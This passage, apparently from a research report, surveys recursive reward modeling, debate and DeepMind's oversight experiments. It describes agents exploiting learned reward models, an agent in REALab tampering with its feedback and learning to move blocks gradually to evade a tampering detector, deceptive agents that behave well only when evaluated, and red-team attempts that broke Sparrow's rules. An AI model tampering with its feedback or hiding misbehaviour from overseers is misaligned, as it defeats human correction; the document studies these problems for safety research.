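Here b is the error that arises afresh at each level, even with a perfect helper, for instance because the user clicks on the wrong answer or the reward model generalises badly. The number a measures inheritance. If a is 0.5, each percentage point of error in the helper adds half a point to the next agent's error. If a is 1.2, it adds 1.2 points. The starting value is zero because the first agent has no helper whose mistakes it could inherit. With b = 2%, the error develops as follows:

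| Level | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 6% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 10% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 20% | 51.9% |

When a is below 1, the error settles at b/(1 − a), which is 4% in the first column. When a is 1 or more, the error keeps growing until the formula no longer applies, since no more than 100% of the work can be faulty. Careful labelling reduces b and shrinks every number in the table proportionally, but only lowering a below 1 can make the error level off. The error also depends on how many levels the hierarchy has. Leike expected three to five for most tasks, and at that depth even a = 1.2 is bad but not ruinous.

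Nobody has measured a or b for recursive reward modeling. Researchers would have to train a chain of several agents, deliberately make one helper worse, and record how much worse the next agent became. They would also need to know the right answers independently, which is difficult for tasks that people cannot judge. The value of a would probably vary with the task and the level, so one measurement would not be enough.

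Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, came closest to quantifying the reliability of such a chain. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape the other's oversight, and fitted curves relating success to general ability. They then calculated the chance of success for a chain in which each overseen model becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If each of ten steps had a 95% chance of success, the whole chain would have about a 60% chance.

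The researchers considered a gap of 400 rating points between the first overseer and the final model. In chess, the stronger player would be expected to take about 91% of the points at that gap. The estimated success rate was 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 51.7% for debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. In some games, longer chains did better because the extra steps brought each overseer closer in ability to the model it oversaw, which outweighed the additional chances to fail. These results are extrapolated from tests of single steps. The researchers acknowledge that dependencies between real steps could "compound or attenuate errors", so the value of *a* is still unknown.

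*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents that work on long tasks. It separates repeated exposure, where more steps mean more chances for a fresh error, from contamination, where an agent keeps a faulty result and builds on it. Repeated exposure resembles b, and contamination resembles a.

Leike and colleagues suggested that groups of agents could reduce mistakes, which works if the members make different ones. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that on 55 coding tasks, a vote among workers based on Anthropic's Sonnet models was wrong 14.5% of the time, against 14.7% for the average worker. A vote among three workers with independent errors at that rate would have been wrong only about 6% of the time. A group of helpers from the same family of models may therefore do little to lower the error rate.

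*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), which studies models that call copies of themselves to solve parts of a problem, offers a more hopeful argument. It concedes that mistakes in subtasks may spread, but notes that mistakes in one long chain of reasoning can too. Recursion even has an advantage, because the model discards the intermediate reasoning once a subtask is finished, so errors in that reasoning cannot mislead other parts of the computation. The argument applies less well to training, because a wrong answer still gets passed on and distorts the feedback the next agent learns from. Discarding the reasoning can also make it harder for the user to see where the answer went wrong.

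### From a good reward to an aligned agent

Even if the first four premises hold and the reward is right, the agent could misgeneralise its goal, as happened with the agent that followed the wrong guide through the coloured spheres.

Hubinger considers an agent that deceives its overseers the greater danger. He therefore assessed a version of recursive reward modeling with an added safeguard, in which the user and a helper examine the agent for signs of deceptive or catastrophic behaviour and training penalises what they find. Leike and colleagues had mentioned feedback on an agent's internal reasoning only as an option. Verifying that an agent cares only about its current step could rule out deception, since it would gain nothing by deceiving anyone now for a later advantage. But recursive reward modeling can train agents to pursue long-term results, which may make this check unusable. Hubinger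 also sees a possible benefit in that agents trained this way might become better at inspecting other models.

In *What is inner alignment?*, Leike replies that the problem reduces to ones developers must solve anyway. They can retrain the agent in a new situation if they have a reward they trust there. They also need to detect the change and keep the agent from doing serious harm until retraining is complete. This reply works well for the agent with the spheres but less well for deception, because an agent that behaves well whenever it expects an evaluation shows developers no bad behavior to correct. The reply also requires a trustworthy reward in unfamiliar situations, which the other four premises were supposed to secure for difficult tasks.

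Alex Turner, who later co-wrote Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, rejected the strategy of first perfecting an objective and then making an AI care about nothing else. CHAI, the research center where he worked, reports in its summary *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) that he argued each step involves a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. Leike and colleagues could answer that they asked only for a reward that captures the user's intentions accurately enough, not perfectly. The accuracy needed depends on how hard the agent optimises and how much damage a mistake can do.

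### Google DeepMind's verdict in 2025

In a short passage on recursive reward modeling in 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that the difficulty lies in "deciding what to use as the simpler subproblems to train the helper agents". They did not single out deception or the growth of errors.

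## What DeepMind tested between 2018 and 2022

Between 2018 and 2022, DeepMind's researchers first studied reward modeling without recursion, in games and simulated rooms. From 2021 they turned to language models and looked for ways to make a model's answers easier for people to judge. DeepMind appears to have published no experiment in this period that trained even a short chain of agents. Such an experiment might have shown which subproblems could be given to a helper agent.

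### Atari games with a learned reward

The first of the five challenges in the 2018 proposal was the amount of human feedback needed. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried to reduce it by adding demonstrations to the clip comparisons of 2017. An expert played between three and nine episodes of each of nine games. The agent, which never saw the score, began by imitating the recordings and then trained on a reward model that learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most runs, a program replaced the human annotator and preferred whichever clip had earned more points.

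With about 1,000 comparisons, the agent beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and it outplayed the human expert in Pong and Enduro. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration before a player scores, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone.

This study is the source of the frozen reward model experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduced in their proposal. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent found loopholes in the reward model and its game score plummeted, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary episodes like this when they added fresh comparisons during training.

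They also plotted the learned reward against the real one. When the program annotated the clips, the two agreed reasonably well in most games. When people annotated them, the two agreed well in Enduro and, over longer stretches of play, in Q\*bert and Hero, but poorly in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more learned reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. Annotators also mislabelled 5% to 10% of the clips, which was especially harmful in that game.

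Comparisons also show which clip is better but not by how much. A clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 are both simply preferred to one worth 10. Partly for this reason, the agent in Seaquest learned to shoot enemies but not to bring rescued divers to the surface. It scored about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for an agent trained on the real score, although the second agent received a reward at every step and the first had feedback on less than 1% of its experience.

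These results bear on the first premise of the induction argument, that the first agent is aligned. Pong is one of the easiest tasks to watch, yet people still taught the agent to play a somewhat different game.

### Feedback on imagined behaviour

Fresh feedback corrects a mistake only after the agent has made it, which is too late for a mistake such as driving off a cliff. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), a collaboration between the University of California, Berkeley, and DeepMind, therefore introduced ReQueST, a method for collecting feedback on behaviour the agent has not carried out. ReQueST first learns a model of the environment that predicts the result of each action. It then uses this model to construct imaginary episodes, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.

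The method looks for four kinds of episode. The first is one on which several copies of the reward model disagree, so a label will help resolve the disagreement. The second has the highest predicted reward, which shows the user possible reward hacks before any agent has used them. The third has the lowest predicted reward and supplies examples of danger. The fourth differs as much as possible from everything the user has already labelled. The reward model learns from the labels, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied.

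In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it afterwards. Early on, the reward model wrongly rated moving up and to the right as good even beyond the goal. ReQueST showed the simulated user such moves, and the user marked them as neutral. The final reward model correctly classified every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Reward models trained on real episodes classified none of the unsafe positions correctly, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time.

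The test favoured ReQueST, since Reddy and colleagues had designed the map so that an agent would rarely encounter the trap in ordinary training, and had written the model of this environment by hand. When the agent started in the same place as in training, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives. But it also outperformed them on a car-racing game in which it had to learn the environment model from images.

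*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea again with real people. Contractors spent 160 hours steering through a simulated 3D arena, and the system used this data to learn to predict what the agent would see. In two further rounds of feedback, which took ten hours, contractors watched clips generated by the system and drew a curve showing how good each moment was. The task was to eat three apples without falling off the edge. A standard agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. The ReQueST agent ate two on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all of which happened while contractors were collecting data. The researchers had to add a hand-coded bonus for eating an apple, because the contractors' curves rewarded only being near one.

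Together, these studies made progress on two of the 2018 challenges, which were getting feedback on unfamiliar situations and preventing outcomes that must never occur. Both studies relied on a person who can recognise danger on sight. Reddy and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could do this for a task such as managing a city's public transport.

### Agents that tamper with their feedback

In ordinary simulations, an agent cannot tamper with its reward because the reward arrives through a channel it can't touch. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a simulation without such a channel. Two blocks lie on the floor of a room, and the distance between them is the reward. An agent can earn reward by collecting apples, but it can also raise the reward directly by pushing the blocks apart.

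The blocks stand for anything that carries feedback in the real world, including people. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction. If the assistant gets the user addicted to games, the user becomes easier to please and the ratings go up.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a remedy. A supervisor rates single actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, and the agent tries to get the best rating for each action without planning ahead for later ratings. Each step of training then works as follows:

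1. The agent observes its situation.
2. It draws two actions independently from the same policy, one to carry out and one to ask about.
3. It carries out the first action, which may disturb the blocks.
4. The supervisor rates the second action, and the agent reads the rating from the blocks, where it may be corrupted.
5. Training makes the second action more or less likely according to this rating. The action that the agent carried out gets no credit.

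Suppose the agent can either collect an apple, which deserves a rating of 1, or push the blocks, which deserves 0 but adds 100 to whatever rating is given. If the agent asks for a rating of the action it carries out, pushing gets 100 and collecting gets 1, so it learns to push. Now suppose it chooses the action it asks about independently of the action it carries out, and pushes half the time. The average rating is then 1 + 50 = 51 when it asks about collecting and 0 + 50 = 50 when it asks about pushing. Both averages include the same undeserved 50 points, so collecting stays one point ahead.

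The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let k be the action the agent asks about in situation s, δ(s, k) its true rating, c the corruption and π(k|s) the probability that the policy picks k. The average change to the policy is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇log π(k|s)]

where ∇log π(k|s) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. Because c depends on the action carried out and not on k, its contribution is E[c] · E[∇log π(k|s)]. The second factor is always zero, since the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1 and cannot all rise together. On average, then, the agent learns as if nobody had touched the blocks.

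In the experiment the agent could collect small apples and then unlock a door to a large one. These were the results for five of the agents:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
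| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The detector had caught almost all tampering by an earlier agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Approval did far better than reward even without decoupling, because an agent that doesn't plan ahead has no reason to walk over to the blocks. The approval-trained agent still grabbed the blocks when it passed them on the way to an apple. Decoupling removed this incentive too, and the remaining 6% tampering rate matches that of an agent with nothing to gain from the blocks.

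The proof assumes that tampering shifts the ratings of all actions equally, which Uesato and colleagues considered too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails when an action raises its own rating more than the ratings of other actions, as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is helpful. The supervisor in the experiment was a neural network that could already do the task. A human supervisor would have to judge actions whose results nobody sees, and the researchers suggested that iterated amplification and debate might help.

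Rahtz and colleagues later used the same kind of blocks and had contractors mark any approach to the blocks as bad. They noted that this method works only for tampering that people can recognise, and that more capable systems would require progress on scalable oversight.

### The turn to language models

By 2021 language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 were improving quickly. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) argued in *Alignment of Language Agents* that safety research should pay more attention to systems that act only by producing text. Earlier work had mostly considered agents that move about in the world, such as cleaning robots. Kenton and his colleagues rejected some researchers' view that a system limited to talking could do little harm, though they thought such systems might be easier to control and to question about their reasons. They also expected language systems to reach users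 sooner than robots.

Their main worry was that language is a good medium for deceiving the people who give feedback. They call a message deceptive if the listener's response benefits the agent and would be appropriate if some false claim were true. Withholding information can also count. The definition doesn't require intent, and "benefit" can just mean a higher reward, so a model meets it by earning a good rating from a rater who believes a false answer.

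One response was to have the model show its sources. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained GopherCite, a version of DeepMind's model Gopher. It sends the question to Google Search, reads the resulting pages, and writes an answer with a quotation from one of them, which the software forces to be word for word. Raters compared two answers at a time. They judged whether each was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, then chose the one they preferred. The team trained a reward model on about 33,000 of these comparisons, giving it only the information the raters saw.

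On 115 factual questions, raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported, close to the 83.5% for answers and evidence chosen by people. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, the figure was 67%. On the factual questions, a model trained only on good examples scored 50% with its first answer, and using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers raised that to 80%. When GopherCite said "I don't know" to the 30% of questions with the lowest reward model scores, its success rate on the rest rose above 90% for factual questions and above 80% for explanations.

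On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GopherCite was no more truthful than before. A quotation shows only that someone wrote something, possibly in fiction, and the model could pick misleading passages even from reputable sources. Menick and colleagues suggested that debate might help, since an opponent could point out misleading quotations. As they also noted, the quotation need not be the reason the model gave its answer, so the rater learns something about the claim but little about the model.

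*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) extended the approach to conversation. Its chatbot, Sparrow, can search for information, add a passage from the results to the dialogue and use it to answer. Raters see the same passage. For factual questions, the evidence supported Sparrow's answer 78% of the time. The researchers also divided good conduct into separate rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be a person, and asked raters about one rule at a time. When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. Human raters judged whether it had broken a rule, so this figure leaves out any violations they missed.

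Sparrow's rules resemble the list of aspects of a novel that helpers would check in the 2018 proposal. However, researchers wrote Sparrow's rules, and its reward models learned to imitate judgements made by people.

### Judging the steps or the answer

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) tested what people can miss when they judge only results, as in recursive reward modeling. The DeepMind researchers compared feedback on the final answer with feedback on each step of the reasoning, using school-level word problems. Both led to similar rates of wrong answers, and feedback on answers required less labelling. But a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and reducing such cases required feedback on the steps or a reward model that approximated it. The researchers' best results lowered the share of wrong answers from a previous best of 16.8%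 to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

The researchers advised judging outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and judging the process in most other cases. Recursive reward modeling is meant for tasks without such a measure, so this advice counts somewhat against judging only the results.

### The missing test of recursion

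None of these experiments trained one agent to help people evaluate the next. Reddy and colleagues mentioned recursive reward modeling as a way to extend their method to tasks that users cannot judge, but left it to future work. In 2021 Kenton and colleagues wrote that recursive reward modeling, iterated amplification and debate had "only been empirically investigated in toy domains".

GopherCite came closest, because its quotations helped people judge answers they might not have been able to check from memory. But the same model wrote the answer and chose the quotation, and it was rewarded for both at once. The researchers did not train a second agent with the model's help, so the experiment could not show whether a helper's mistakes carry over to the next agent. In 2022, OpenAI tested a related idea with models that wrote critiques to help people find flaws in summaries, and Google DeepMind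 later studied raters who had AI assistance.

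## Researchers who moved between DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute

In 2018 Jan Leike was first author on DeepMind's proposal for recursive reward modeling, and Geoffrey Irving was first author on OpenAI's proposal for debate. By 2022 Leike had moved to OpenAI, and Irving led a team at DeepMind. In the following years DeepMind's oversight research came to concentrate on debate. Irving's move may explain this shift, but DeepMind's researchers have also given technical reasons. The dates of the moves allow a partial test of both explanations.

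### Leike takes recursive reward modeling to OpenAI

DeepMind and OpenAI had worked together before either man moved. Leike at DeepMind and Paul Christiano at OpenAI co-authored the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons with other researchers. Five of the 2018 proposal's six authors worked at DeepMind, and the sixth, David Krueger of the Canadian research institute Mila, worked on it as a DeepMind intern.

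According to the Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, Leike worked at DeepMind from 2017 to 2021 and at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024. The site alone is weak evidence, but his publications fit those dates. For instance, "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", a 2022 OpenAI paper, lists him and Christiano among its co-authors. According to the same site, he joined OpenAI to lead its alignment research and later co-led its Superalignment team, which the company announced in July 2023.

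Jan Leike continued to pursue recursive reward modeling after he moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, but in his 2022 essay on OpenAI's approach he gave it the narrower purpose of helping people supervise AI systems that do alignment research.

He kept that aim after moving to Anthropic, where his public profile listed him as alignment team lead in April 2026. That month Leike (2026) explained on X why his team had set an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that carries out safety research, to work on scalable oversight. He wrote that most alignment research is hard to grade, and that progress on oversight would let such systems take on problems that people can supervise only weakly. The post shows that he was still working on the problem he had posed in 2018, but it does not mention a chain of agents that help to evaluate one another.

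*Alignment is not solved*, an essay on Leike's blog, suggests why the need for such a chain may not have seemed pressing. It describes current alignment work as "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

Evan Hubinger, a critic of recursive reward modeling, was also at Anthropic by September 2026, as its alignment science lead, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). In 2020, he had called the method's outer alignment an open question.

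### Irving brings debate to DeepMind

Irving worked in computer graphics and mathematics before moving to AI safety. His LawZero biography, *Geoffrey Irving*, lists work on computational physics and geometry at several companies, including the film studio Pixar, and then a Google Brain project that used neural networks to prove theorems. At OpenAI he led a group called the Reflection Team and hired Beth Barnes, whose experiments with human debaters uncovered the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can find the flaw.

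By July 2022, Irving led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, which covered both long-term AI safety and the safety of language models. In a podcast episode that month, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan (2022) discussed three of the team's projects with him and presented all three as steps towards debate. One used language models to find inputs that make other language models misbehave. Another was GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations. The third tried to estimate how uncertain a reward model should be about the quality of an answer. The projects relate to debate because a debater has to find flaws and produce evidence, and a judge should know when to be unsure.

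GopherCite did little to test recursive reward modeling, but its senior researcher was working towards a different goal.

Irving also brought an interest in human judges. He and Amanda Askell had argued in an article that AI safety needs social scientists, and he wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that he was working with social scientists in governance, ethics and psychology at DeepMind.

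In an interview recorded in June 2026, Irving told Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, about a disagreement with Dario Amodei, his co-author on the debate proposal and now Anthropic's chief executive. In 2018 or 2019, when both were at OpenAI, Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would generalise to good behaviour as it grew. Irving doubted this, and his time at DeepMind gave him more reason to. The chatbot Sparrow had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things, but when the researchers then trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

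In a theoretical paper on doubly efficient debate dated 27 November 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and a third author all gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation. They mentioned recursive reward modeling in one sentence, as an alternative to debate. Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 to join the British government.

### Debate theory in a government institute

Irving joined the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as a research director in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that progress on safety was too slow compared with progress in AI, and that too few technical people worked on helping governments and companies coordinate. He had asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

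In a later essay, *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalled that he had expected to give up technical safety work, including debate, and advise policymakers instead. He had believed, in what he now calls "a bad take", that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which have the best models and the most computing power.

At first Irving worked mostly on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. This work soon included debate. A May 2025 paper, listed in the bibliography *Geoffrey Irving* on the site CSAuthors, sketches a safety case for alignment based on debate. The paper on prover-estimator debate followed a month later. In this protocol, one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other gives a probability for each. Irving was an author of the paper and also presented the protocol online. At DeepMind, Shah and Farquhar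 (2026) count the same paper among their own team's results in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*.

The collaboration continued in February 2026, when Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, studied how much of a debate a judge has to read. Its authors came from Google DeepMind, AISI and two universities. The affiliations on four of the papers show how the work moved:

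| Paper | Authors at DeepMind | Authors elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modeling (2018) | Leike, Everitt, Martic, Maini, Legg | Krueger (Mila) |
| Debate (2018) | None | Irving, Christiano, Amodei (OpenAI) |
| Doubly efficient debate (2023) | Brown-Cohen, Irving, Piliouras | None |
| *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) | Brown-Cohen, Piliouras | Irving, Marshall (AISI), Newman (University of Haifa), Szegedy (Rutgers University) |

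Irving's affiliation changes from paper to paper, while Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras stay at DeepMind and keep writing with him. Nobody who wrote the 2018 proposal for recursive reward modeling co-wrote any of the three debate papers.

Google DeepMind and AISI also work together on other subjects. Shah and Farquhar mention a joint study of the practical difficulties of monitoring deployed AI systems, and AISI has announced a broader partnership under a new research agreement.

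By June 2026 Irving had moved again, becoming cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit that researches how to align superintelligent AI. He started it with Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts of AISI's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, another research organisation. He planned to remain an adviser to AISI. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes an unusually large grant for such work, with $108 million guaranteed and the rest dependent on hiring and computing needs.

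Debate is one of several subjects in Resolution's programme, along with learning theory and game theory. The founders warn that debate would be useless if its safe outcomes existed in theory but practical training could not reach them. Irving, the person most closely associated with debate, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that no single bet in alignment is all that likely to work.

### The team at Google DeepMind

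Rohin Shah joined DeepMind after his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2022 he was the first author of DeepMind's paper on goal misgeneralisation. Anca Dragan also had a Berkeley background, and in 2019 she worked with DeepMind researchers on ReQueST, a method for collecting feedback on imagined behaviour.

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) lists Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr as the leaders of the AGI Safety and Alignment team. One half of the team, AGI Alignment, had subteams for scalable oversight and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The other half, Frontier Safety, tested models for dangerous capabilities. The team belonged to a larger organisation under Dragan that also handled safety training for Gemini, Google's main family of models. Shane Legg, the last author of the 2018 proposal,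 was the team's executive sponsor.

Irving left while the team was expanding. It had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, nearly doubling in less than two years to between 30 and 50 members, depending on who counts as a member. Amplified oversight had been one of the leaders' three "big bets" over the previous year and a half.

In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar described the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, now abbreviated ASAT, as Google DeepMind's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. Its 2024 remit was worded almost identically, but its daily work had changed. The team now put more effort into getting its methods into Google's products and internal systems. A new area, Deep Alignment, worked with the Gemini teams on the behaviour of current models. The researchers had previously avoided this work because they considered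 those models a poor guide to future risks. Frontier Safety had spread to many other teams across Google.

The team continued to work on amplified oversight, mostly through experiments with debate. These experiments were still unpublished in July 2026, so a count of published papers would understate the team's commitment to the area.

### Did the people change the method?

The timing suggests that researchers took their ideas with them when they moved. Recursive reward modeling appeared in OpenAI's plans once Leike worked there, and DeepMind's projects began to turn towards debate under Irving. The author lists fit this too, because none of the researchers behind the 2018 proposal signed a later paper on debate theory. One might expect at least one of them to have done so if they had been persuaded by better arguments.

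But DeepMind's researchers could have learned about debate without Irving. Leike and colleagues had already taken their analogy from logic from the debate paper in 2018, and in 2021 Kenton and colleagues discussed recursive reward modeling, iterated amplification and debate side by side. Irving could add the time and authority to pursue one of these methods. Zachary Kenton was the first author of both the 2021 paper and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), so at least one researcher who knew all three methods well went on to work on debate.

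DeepMind kept working on debate after Irving left in December 2023, which suggests that its interest did not depend on his presence. The team ran experiments on debate in 2024 and got disappointing results. Shah and colleagues blamed them mainly on models that were poor judges, and planned to train better judges and then the debaters. Two years later, debate took up most of the effort in this area. Irving's departure is the closest thing to a test of his influence, but it is an imperfect one, because he went on writing theory with DeepMind's researchers from outside, and because a team that has hired people and built tools for one method has reasons to continue with it whatever its merits.

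The rival explanation is that debate avoids a technical difficulty. In their 2025 plan, Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that the difficult part of recursive reward modeling is choosing the simpler subproblems on which to train the helpers. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to find the weak point, so nobody has to list subproblems beforehand. This reason appeared in print more than a year after the 2023 paper on doubly efficient debate, so it may have justified a choice the team had already made. But Leike and colleagues had already raised the difficulty in 2018, when they worried about who would list the aspects of a novel that the helpers should check.

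DeepMind had also apparently never tested the recursion, so the change was mainly a decision about which untested idea to try, and such decisions depend heavily on who is involved. Irving's arrival probably explains why DeepMind took up debate when it did. The technical reasons are a better explanation for why the team stayed with it after he left and the first experiments went badly. Neither his two essays about AISI nor the team's accounts of 2024 and 2026 attribute the choice to his arrival. Without a statement from the people who set the agenda around 2021, his influence can only be inferred from dates and author lists.

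## Debate and doubly efficient debate

Debate, which DeepMind's team later took up under Irving, is a game in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Irving and colleagues proposed it in May 2018, six months before DeepMind's paper on recursive reward modeling. They proved that, in theory, the game lets a judge settle questions far beyond the judge's own ability if the debaters have unlimited computation. In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replaced the unlimited honest debater with an efficient one, but their version covers fewer questions.

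### The 2018 game

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides who wins.

Debate is a zero-sum game in which each debater trains to maximise its chance of winning. A single model can play both sides, much as Go programs improve by playing against themselves, and a reward model that predicts the judge's verdicts can decide most of the training debates. After training, the model can answer without a debate.

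In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters, Alice and Bob, discuss where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Bob's first answer would have missed the passport problem, and one who stopped after Alice's objection would not have known about the faster service. The debate should therefore continue until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

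Unlike in a courtroom, nobody has to defend a false answer, and Bob can win by refuting just one of Alice's statements. Alice also cannot switch to a new answer, such as Hawaii, halfway through, because she would be conceding that Bali is better than Alaska.

### One path through the tree

A complete case for Alaska would have to cover every other destination, every objection and every reply. These form a tree that branches at each statement, so a debate of ten statements, with ten options for each, could go ten billion ways. The judge follows only one of them, but it is informative if both debaters are strong. As with the helper that looks for a plan's greatest weakness, a case that survives Bob's best attack would also have survived his weaker ones.

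Irving and colleagues turned this picture into a theorem by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and assuming that both debaters play perfectly. The debaters' turns then correspond to the alternating "there is" and "for every" that Leike and colleagues borrowed for recursive reward modeling. Every problem in PSPACE is known to take this form, with a number of statements that grows only polynomially. Alice can then always win if the true answer is yes, and Bob can always win if it is no.

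Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice claims there are 169. She must also say how many are below 500 and how many are above, and because these counts must add up to 169, at least one is false. Bob points to a false one, Alice splits that range in half again, and after about ten rounds the range contains a single number. Alice might now have to claim that 801 is prime. The judge finds that 801 is 9 × 89 and declares Bob the winner, having only added a few numbers and tested one. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false count to attack.

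### The central assumption

When humans judge debates between trained models, whether debate works depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, they hope that the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They stress that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

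Their own small experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. Two debaters, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate in which the liar had to name the false digit in advance. When the liar could adapt the lie during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

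In their 2018 proposal, Leike and colleagues called these results promising but asked whether the central assumption holds for anything other than easily checked facts. The experiment could not answer this, because revealed pixels always showed their true values. They also asked whether people can judge a debate accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

Irving and colleagues had similar worries. If the judge already believes a false statement, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. They thought short statements would help, since Alice would need many of them to manipulate the judge and Bob could expose the attempt. The PSPACE theorem does not cover these problems because its judge is an algorithm that makes no mistakes.

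### Debaters without limits

The theorem also assumes debaters with unrealistic computing power. For example, it covers counting all primes of up to 100 digits. The judge would need only about 330 rounds of halving, but the debaters would have to know the exact counts. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite requires roughly 10⁵⁰ steps, which would take a computer performing a billion billion steps per second about three trillion trillion years.

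No trained model can do this, and the theorem does not establish who wins when both debaters have limited computing power. The liar may even have the advantage, because Alice can invent a count instantly, while Bob has to work out the true counts to know which half is wrong.

### Efficient debaters and scarce human judgement

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly efficient debate, in which both the honest debater and the judge have limited time. The debate concerns a step-by-step computation, which can be as informal as following written instructions. In one example, the instructions are to review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with clear methodological flaws, and deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement.

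They model this judgement as an oracle. In complexity theory, an oracle answers any question in a single step without revealing how. Here it answers yes or no. A debater's query represents a model predicting what a person would say. When the judge queries the oracle, a real person answers, so only the judge's queries take human time.

The black box is also why there are two debaters. A known theorem shows that a single untrusted adviser can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem. The proof requires an exact mathematical description of the problem, which nobody has for human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem is false when computations can consult a black box, and they use competition between debaters to get around this.

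Their definition gives a debate protocol three costs: the honest debater's running time, the judge's running time, and the number q of queries that the judge makes to the oracle. It also sets two probabilities, c above one half and s below it. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. The protocol decides a class of questions if it meets two conditions:

- If the true answer is yes, an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
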